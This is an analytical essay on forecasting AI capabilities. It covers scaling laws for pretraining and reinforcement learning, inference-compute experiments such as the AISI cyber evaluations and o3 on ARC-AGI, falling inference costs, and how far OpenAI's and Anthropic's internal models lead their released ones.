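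OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

GPT-4 was also easier to forecast than a model from 2026 would be. Its pretrained version did about as well on multiple-choice exams as the finished one, so a forecast of pretraining accounted for most of its performance on those exams. Much more of a reasoning model's performance comes from reinforcement learning, which a forecast of pretraining doesn't cover.

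### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a scaling law for RL. (One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) They measured the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted a curve that levels off:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

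R0 is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The results closely followed the forecasts.

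These forecasts extend to only two or three times the compute covered by the data, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extended to 10,000 times. RL is harder to forecast from a small run because, when C is far below Cmid, the formula's gain is approximately (A − R0) × (C / Cmid)^B. In that range, a low ceiling (A) with an early midpoint (Cmid) produces almost the same curve as a high ceiling with a late midpoint.

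For example, suppose two methods both start at a pass rate of 10% and B is 1. Method X has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 20,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, their pass rates are 13.6% and 13.8%, and random variation would hide the difference. After 100,000 GPU-hours, they are 46% and 77%.

Ceilings do differ in practice. Khatri and colleagues raised one from 52% to 61% by doing part of the calculation at higher numerical precision. They also found that some methods that look better with little compute are worse with a lot of it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance usually levels off only beyond the amount of compute that most groups with limited resources can reach. Its forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but those in coding and planning were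 more erratic.

Leading developers disclose little about their forecasts. Ted Moskovitz, who heads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, spoke at a 2026 conference covered in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. His team passes its most useful experiments to the people who decide on large training runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute. Moskovitz said that controlled experiments are hard because so many variables change at once, and that researchers need to know what they can't conclude from an experiment. Kaplan, also at Anthropic, says loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Neither gives figures for how accurate Anthropic's forecasts have been.

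### From loss to capability

Loss is an average over many tokens, so most of its irregularities cancel out. Success on a particular task isn't smoothed in this way, and steady progress can look like a sudden jump, as with the fifty-step programs described earlier. The table applies the formula OpenAI used for HumanEval to a single problem, on the assumption that the negative logarithm of the pass rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

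| Compute | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6.90 | 0.1% |
| 10× | 3.45 | 3% |
| 100× | 1.73 | 18% |
| 1,000× | 0.86 | 42% |
| 10,000× | 0.43 | 65% |

A tester who gave each model ten attempts would probably see no successes from the first two models and conclude that they lacked the ability. With thousands of attempts, the tester could measure both pass rates and see the trend. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and lets the forecaster adjust k. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success when k is 1,000.

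Researchers disagree about how many apparent jumps are of this kind. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolation. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps depend heavily on how performance is scored, and that a jump on one metric can be a smooth curve on another.

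Du (2024) defended emergence by defining an emergent ability as one that appears only in models whose pretraining loss has fallen below some level. Extrapolating from models with a higher loss therefore can't reveal every ability that will appear at a lower loss. Lourie and colleagues, reviewing this literature in 2026, conclude that carefully chosen scores remove some but not all of the irregularity.

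A developer deciding whether to pay for a large run needs a score on which small models already show the trend. OpenAI had such a score for most HumanEval problems but not for the hardest 15.

Tests of forecasts for individual tasks have given mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. A more flexible curve might fit some of the other 61%, but a forecaster would have to know which curve to use before seeing the large model's result.

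*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast task scores instead of fitting a curve chosen in advance. The network uses the losses on individual tokens, which contain information that is lost in the average. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were on average 44% better than those from a standard S-shaped curve.

Another approach is to forecast the loss and then look up what existing models with that loss can do. According to Lourie and colleagues, a 2025 study found that models with equal pretraining loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even if their sizes and architectures differ. This helps a developer compare designs trained on the same data, but it doesn't help much with a new leading model, which usually has new data, heavy RL training and a loss that no earlier model has reached.

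### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Developers use a ladder to forecast the results of one recipe. They also use small runs to choose between recipes, but they may choose the wrong one if a method's advantage depends on the size of the run.

Suppose that the exponents in the first example, 0.05 and 0.045, belong to two methods that tie at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP, the method with the higher exponent has a reducible loss of 1.12 and the other has 1.11, so a developer who tested them at that size would slightly prefer the wrong one. At 10^26 FLOP, the method with the higher exponent has a reducible loss of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the other, and it could reach 0.60 with a third of the compute.

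If a method with exponent b ties with a method with a lower exponent a at compute C0, then at compute C it reduces the compute needed by a factor of

(C / C0)^(1 − a/b)

With these exponents the factor grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's compute advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. They trained versions of both with up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to compute levels typical of 2017, they estimated a ratio of about 77. At 2023 levels, they estimated 352, even for an early version of the Transformer.

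Most of the other changes tested, such as new activation functions and better optimizers, reduced the compute needed by less than half, and the reduction was about the same at every size. A small laboratory could have discovered and measured those improvements. But the Transformer and the corrected rule for balancing parameters and data account for 88% of the reconstructed efficiency gain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

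The 88% figure is extrapolated from very small models to runs far larger than any in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that a thorough search for better LSTM settings could shrink the gap. The increase from 7.9 to 29 is firmer evidence, because they observed it directly. They conclude that limits on compute make efficient methods harder to discover as well as harder to benefit from, and that some useful methods may look harmful in small tests.

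Davidson (2026) asks in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* how much it matters for a leading company that some algorithms help more at larger scales. A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the stock of chips barely grows. The company then couldn't rely on ever larger runs to get a new method's full benefit, so past measurements of progress might be too optimistic.

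Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each new model with their own recent methods. In a made-up example, a model from 2026 uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the company's 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, so efficiency seems to have improved a little over threefold. The company could instead test the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

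The same reasoning suggests that a close rival loses little by testing at a slightly smaller scale. In the example with two methods, the better one reduces the compute needed at 10^26 FLOP by a factor of 3.2. A rival who tested it with a third of that compute would measure a factor of 2.8 and choose correctly. A university testing it at 10^20 FLOP would measure a factor of 0.8, so the method would seem to increase the compute needed.

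### Experiments and forecasts by outsiders

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) show what outsiders can learn from small experiments. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. Their largest runs took 10^19 FLOP, about nine hours on one A100 at full speed. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were largely independent.

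Patel and Han doubt that the same ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many improvements to model recipes were also meant to keep enormous runs stable and affordable, a benefit that a small run can't measure.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings support the same conclusion, though Patel and Han's comparison leaves out the largest improvement in the earlier period because their 2019 starting recipe was already a Transformer. A company with a large cluster could repeat the experiment at 10^24 FLOP to find out whether data still matters most.

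Outsiders can also make forecasts without training anything. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the hundreds of open models that already exist. It assumes that a few general capabilities determine a model's benchmark scores, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Researchers can then fit one curve across many model families.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested several forecasting methods that rely on public information in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Each method forecast a benchmark score from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some forecast the score directly, while others first forecast a general measure of capability, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The general measure was either a single score that summarised several benchmarks or a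 rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and forecast the next one, then repeated this with more of the data each time. The table gives the typical error for the best models on six benchmarks, in percentage points. It uses the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses.

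| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used no information about compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the release date helps because it reflects both larger training runs and better methods. An error of eight points is small enough to predict roughly how capable the next generation will be. But there are few top models, and some of the forecast periods were only about two months long, so the tests provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead.

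Their longer-range forecasts were much less certain. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems, they forecast that models would score 54% in January 2026 with a simple setup and 87% with the best available tools and prompts. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, their best guess was that models would match experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They also warned that progress might be faster than forecast because their data came mostly from models that predate reasoning models.

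Extrapolating from dates works only while the trend continues. Cotra and Denain place the break in OpenAI's pretraining trend in February 2026. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about a seventh of the fall in loss that followed. OpenAI didn't publish the figures until November, so outsiders could not have seen the change as it happened. OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether larger runs or better methods caused the break.

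### How much of the advantage needs large compute

Forecasting pretraining loss takes very little compute by the standards of a leading company. If the smaller runs for a planned run of 10^26 FLOP stop at a ten-thousandth of that size, the largest of them takes 10^22 FLOP, which 53 A100s could supply in a week at full speed. Even 256 attempts at that size would use 2.6% of the large run's compute, and larger models need less tuning. Many organisations could afford these smaller runs, but without the leading company's recipe and data they could forecast only the results of their own models.

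Earlier large runs make the forecast more precise. In the first example, uncertainty about the exponent left a gap of 0.03 between the two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP. A company that had already trained a model with 10^25 FLOP and measured its reducible loss at 0.60 would extrapolate only tenfold. Its forecasts would be 0.535 and 0.541, a gap of about 0.006. The company would also know what a model with nearly the same loss as the planned one can do after RL, which outsiders can't learn from a series of small models.

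Large compute matters most for methods that help only at scale and for RL. In the published RL experiments, researchers had to use a third to a half of the final compute before they could forecast the result. At that ratio, a group with a hundredth of a leader's compute can't make the same forecast, and the leader learns the likely result only partway through the run.

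## Running existing models with more compute to preview later ones

Small training runs can be used to forecast what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do. Another way to look ahead is to spend far more than usual on running an existing model. If the extra inference lets the model do something it normally can't, and running costs keep falling, ordinary users will be able to afford that capability later.

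### Ways to spend more on inference

A user can let a model reason for longer or have it make many separate attempts. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) call these methods sequential and parallel. When the model makes many attempts, a checker, a vote or a scoring model has to pick one. Some systems combine the two methods by branching into several lines of reasoning and developing the better ones.

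Agents offer further ways to spend compute. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools such as a command line, and a user can let it run for longer. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, long runs need compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its record with a summary. A user can also put several agents on one task, though copies of the same agent may all make the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites studies in which the results depended on how different the agents were and on the software around them, as well as on their number.

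### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt will probably make it look incapable, and ten attempts give only an 18% chance of at least one success. A hundred attempts raise that chance to about 87%, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13. Extra attempts help most on problems the model can solve occasionally, and they don't help if its chance of success is zero.

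The formula overstates the result when p is an average over problems of different difficulty. If a model succeeds 4% of the time on half of the problems in a test and never on the other half, the average is still 2%, but a hundred attempts at each problem would solve only 49% of the test. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper limit whenever attempts are correlated in this way. In the data they analysed, attempts at the same problem were close to independent, so the formula should work better for a single problem than for a whole benchmark.

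Someone also has to pick out the right answer from the attempts. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, but most questions have no check that reliable. A common substitute is to choose the answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make this method more likely to choose the wrong one. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the selection method still chose the right answer for only 38% of them.

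An imperfect checker also limits the gain. Suppose p is 2% and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. It then accepts 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones out of 10,000 attempts, so about a third of the accepted answers are wrong, and more attempts don't lower that share. If p is 0.1%, it accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. Checking errors therefore limit the gain most on the hardest problems, which are the ones a preview is meant to test.

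### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

The best evidence on larger budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Testers usually limit the number of tokens or steps an agent can use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) covers private hacking tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised these limits to between 10 and 50 times the usual level. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps.

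In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

AISI also tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks against two computer networks. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. One of the simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

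*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended AISI's work beyond hacking. It draws on 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of these, three generations each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus, were run on five benchmarks under identical conditions. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without, and could submit many answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the usual one, or above the top of the usual range.

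| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

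The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also used existing results from ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and from five models on The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million.

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits are already high. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. On TerminalBench and the short hacking tasks, every model was still improving at the highest limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

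On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. Even the lower figure overstates what a user would gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, and a user with no way to check the answers wouldn't know which one to pick.

They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Long tasks need enough tokens in each attempt to make progress, so the formula for repeated attempts describes them poorly.

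AISI summarises hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. With the higher limit, the horizon also doubled about 1.6 times as often over the past year.

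Much of the apparent pace of progress depends on the tester's token budget. Agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers newer models' scores the most because they are the ones that could have finished those tasks.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

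An expensive preview from December 2024 is now old enough to compare with later models. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and AI models found hard. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of an early version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle, or $456,000 for the whole test. A person would have solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

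GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year, and ARC Prize argues that no amount of extra compute would have gotten GPT-4 to o3's results. Most of the improvement came from a better model, and using 172 times as much compute added another 12 points.

*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that by December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had matched the early o3's expensive ARC-AGI result at a small fraction of the cost. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the early o3 on most of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. High scores also didn't require a general-purpose model, since a combination of cheap programs from ARC Prize's competition could already score 81% in 2024.

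### How far ahead a large budget looks

The argument that running an existing model with more compute can preview later models combines two trends. Spending more on a reasoning model improves its results, and the cost of any given result soon falls. An Epoch AI researcher presents these trends together in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the second trend for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and the cost fell about 13-fold a year.

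If a tester spends M times the normal budget and costs fall by a factor of c each year, the same result will fit a normal budget after

ln(M) / ln(c) years

With a budget 100 times the normal one and a 13-fold yearly fall, the lead is ln(100) / ln(13) = 4.61 / 2.56, or about 1.8 years. This is the formula for a lead in training, with the ratio of budgets in place of the ratio of compute.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The table shows the length of the preview in months.

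| Yearly fall in cost | 10× budget | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| 13-fold | 11 | 22 | 32 |
| 75-fold | 6 | 13 | 19 |

A capability that appears only with a very large budget is new, so its cost should fall quickly at first. If the rate of decline slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, spending 100 times as much previews capabilities about 16 months ahead instead of 22.

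Normal budgets also grow. The usual token limit for FrontierMath has risen from 100,000 to 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. If users doubled their spending per task every year, the 22-month preview would shrink to 17 months.

Other estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that costs fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and score. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates of 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

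*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents the evidence that fits the preview argument least well. Its index of 21,024 posted prices shows that the price of AI of constant quality only about halved each year. At that rate, a 100-fold budget would give a preview of more than six years. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

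Roodman and Bye's figure is probably the better guide to when a capability becomes affordable, because they look for the cheapest way to get a result, whereas Zhu's index covers prices across the market. But their benchmarks don't cover long agent runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, while savings in tokens were uneven. If that continues, the cost of long tasks may fall more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

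### Comparing the preview with later models

Where there is enough evidence to check, the price of a capability has usually fallen faster than the average of 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, which is 725 times cheaper according to Roodman and Bye. At the average rate, that fall would have taken 31 months. Similarly, o3's 172-fold budget on ARC-AGI would have given a two-year preview at the average rate, but a public model matched the score after about one year.

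AISI's results provide a test on longer tasks. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, which at the average rate should preview capabilities 14 months ahead. It raised the time horizon from 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. The two figures are close, but horizons this long are rough estimates because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

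The next models arrived ahead of that schedule. Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that Anthropic gave AISI to test, solved all six of those long tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. In AISI's earlier experiment, the best models of November 2025 had needed more than 10 million tokens for some tasks. If the hardest tasks in the two tests were similar, the larger token budget had previewed later capabilities only about five months early. But this compares token counts, and a token from a newer model may cost more.

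Running GPT-4o with more inference compute would have been a poor guide to the progress that followed. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Eighteen months later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 with the same number of tokens. At the average rate, a tester would have needed 47 times as many tokens to look 18 months ahead. With that many, GPT-4o would have reached only about 3.4 steps, even if it had gained as much from each tenfold increase as AISI observed in the best case.

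Running a model with more compute reveals abilities that it already has in an unreliable form, but can't show what new training methods will add. Some weaker models also use many tokens without much benefit. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra but scored 0.48, compared with Astra's 0.75. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models spend longer reasoning.

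### Who can use this method

Anyone who can pay for access to a public model can run these experiments, including a government evaluator. At $10 an attempt, AISI could try each of its 71 short hacking tasks five times for about $3,550 per model. An organisation with plenty of chips can also download an open-weight model and run it as much as it likes. So compute gives an advantage even to organisations that have never trained a leading model. Laws that count only training compute don't cover this use.

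The advantage grows slowly with spending. If each doubling of the budget adds four points to the success rate, a 20-point improvement requires a 32-fold increase in the budget, and the next 20 points require another 32-fold increase. A developer gets more computation than an outsider for the same money because it pays only the running cost of its own models, not the retail price. It can also spend the budget on an internal model that outsiders cannot use.

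## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how good companies' internal models were. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in the year, estimated that the best public models could do tasks of a little over an hour with 80% reliability, and that the best internal models could do longer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic then published figures for internal models within two weeks of each other. Both companies' best internal models seem to be two or three months ahead of their best released ones, but converting scores into months requires an estimate of how fast models are improving, which people disagree about.

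### The published figures

OpenAI published its figures first, on November 22. Pachocki writes that the decision took some thought, because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The figures give the losses of 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November has a loss of 0.732.

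Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the probability that a model typically assigned to the correct next token. This was 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the internal model. The internal model's gain over GPT-6.2 Astra is about a fifth of GPT-6.2 Astra's gain over GPT-4.

Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The table gives the 2026 figures that 机器之心 took from the charts.

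| Model | Status | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Released in June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | Released in September | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Released in September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Released in November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

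The table's date for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which is dated September. The date for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviewed that model's documentation as news on November 11. 机器之心 puts both releases somewhat earlier.

The November model is the most capable one that Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI's internal model may be at an earlier stage of development. OpenAI gave no capability score for it, and a developer can measure loss before starting reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had only just finished pretraining the model, the company knew that a better model was coming but couldn't yet use it.

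*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, not the losses themselves. The AECI covers both companies' released models and scores GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. However, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which probably favours Claude. Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's internal model, so the figures don't show which company has the better unreleased model. Google, xAI and Meta may also have strong internal models. Mowshowitz has called on Google and other developers to publish their own losses.

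Even AECI scores from different Anthropic documents can't safely be compared. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) points out that the documentation for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 for approved users, lists a score of 177.12, which is 2.3 points below the score in Kaplan's chart. A change in the set of tests may explain the difference. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* describes an earlier case in which Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the scores of all the models on the chart shifted slightly. The gap between 179.4 and 186.3 is more trustworthy because both numbers come from the same chart.

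### Converting the gaps into months

To convert a gap into time, divide it by the rate at which models are improving. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, so OpenAI's gap is

(0.761 − 0.732) / 0.156 = 0.19 years, or 2.2 months

For Anthropic, the usual rate is 29 AECI points a year, which gives

(186.3 − 179.4) / 29 = 0.24 years, or 2.9 months

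The second rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusually deep access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the analysis, but they can study the chart, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, drew several alternative trend lines through it. A line through only the Opus models, which are smaller than the Mythos models, rises by 34.8 points a year. dprkay notes that this can't continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones.

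The choice of rate matters far more than any error in the scores.

| Gap | Rate per year | Basis of the rate | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 0.029 of loss | 0.156 | OpenAI models since February 2026 | 2.2 |
| | 0.041 | Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 9 |
| | 0.022 | OpenAI models from 2022 to early 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic, 6.9 AECI points | 34.8 | Opus models | 2.4 |
| | 29 | METR's trend | 2.9 |
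| | 14 | Best public models since September 2024 | 6 |
| Anthropic, 0.012 of loss | 0.022 | Released Claude models, April to November 2026 | 6.5 |

By Epoch AI's figure, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its own index since the first reasoning models came out. This rate is a poor match for Anthropic's gap because it covers a period of slower progress and uses a slightly different scale. According to a commenter in Lifland's thread, Epoch AI gives Fable 5.2 a score of 173, more than six points below the model's AECI.

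Another way to measure Anthropic's lead, without assuming a rate of progress, is to find when an internal model first reached the level of a later public one. The internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, and Anthropic released a model with almost the same loss, Fable 5.2, in early November, about three months later. On the AECI, the internal models passed Fable 5.2's score of 179.4 between August and September, which gives a lag of about two months. Both lags are close to the estimate from METR's trend and well below the six-month estimates. They are also easy to compare with the release-day lags of open models, which are the same kind of measurement.

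The lag may be a little longer if Anthropic finished training its internal models some time before the dates on the chart. It also changes with the release schedule. Anthropic's best internal model was 4.4 points ahead of its best released one in September and 6.9 points ahead in November, even though Fable 5.2 came out in between. An estimate of the lag from a single date could easily be off by a month in either direction.

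### Explanations for OpenAI's faster progress

OpenAI's two-month figure depends on the fast rate since February 2026, which is about seven times the earlier one. According to 机器之心, METR puts the speed-up at roughly four- to tenfold. If the earlier rate is right, that range implies a gap of 1.6 to 4 months for OpenAI. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of their fit, so it didn't affect the rate used to convert its lead into months.

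A natural explanation is that AI research itself has sped up. Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for the main alternative, that OpenAI was catching up. After failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, OpenAI finished a model codenamed Spud around March 2026. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The trend broke at about the same time. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to apply its backlog of ideas and then train on a larger scale. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers it the leading explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

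The earlier part of OpenAI's curve supports gw. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5, a larger model. If a company makes almost no progress for that long while its competitors' methods keep improving, one would expect a rapid catch-up.

If pretraining research had accelerated generally, Anthropic's curve should show it too. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the internal model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. The later rate is about two and a half times the earlier one, but the difference nearly disappears if only released models are counted. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but Anthropic's data show no acceleration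 close to sevenfold. Most of OpenAI's acceleration therefore seems to be specific to OpenAI.

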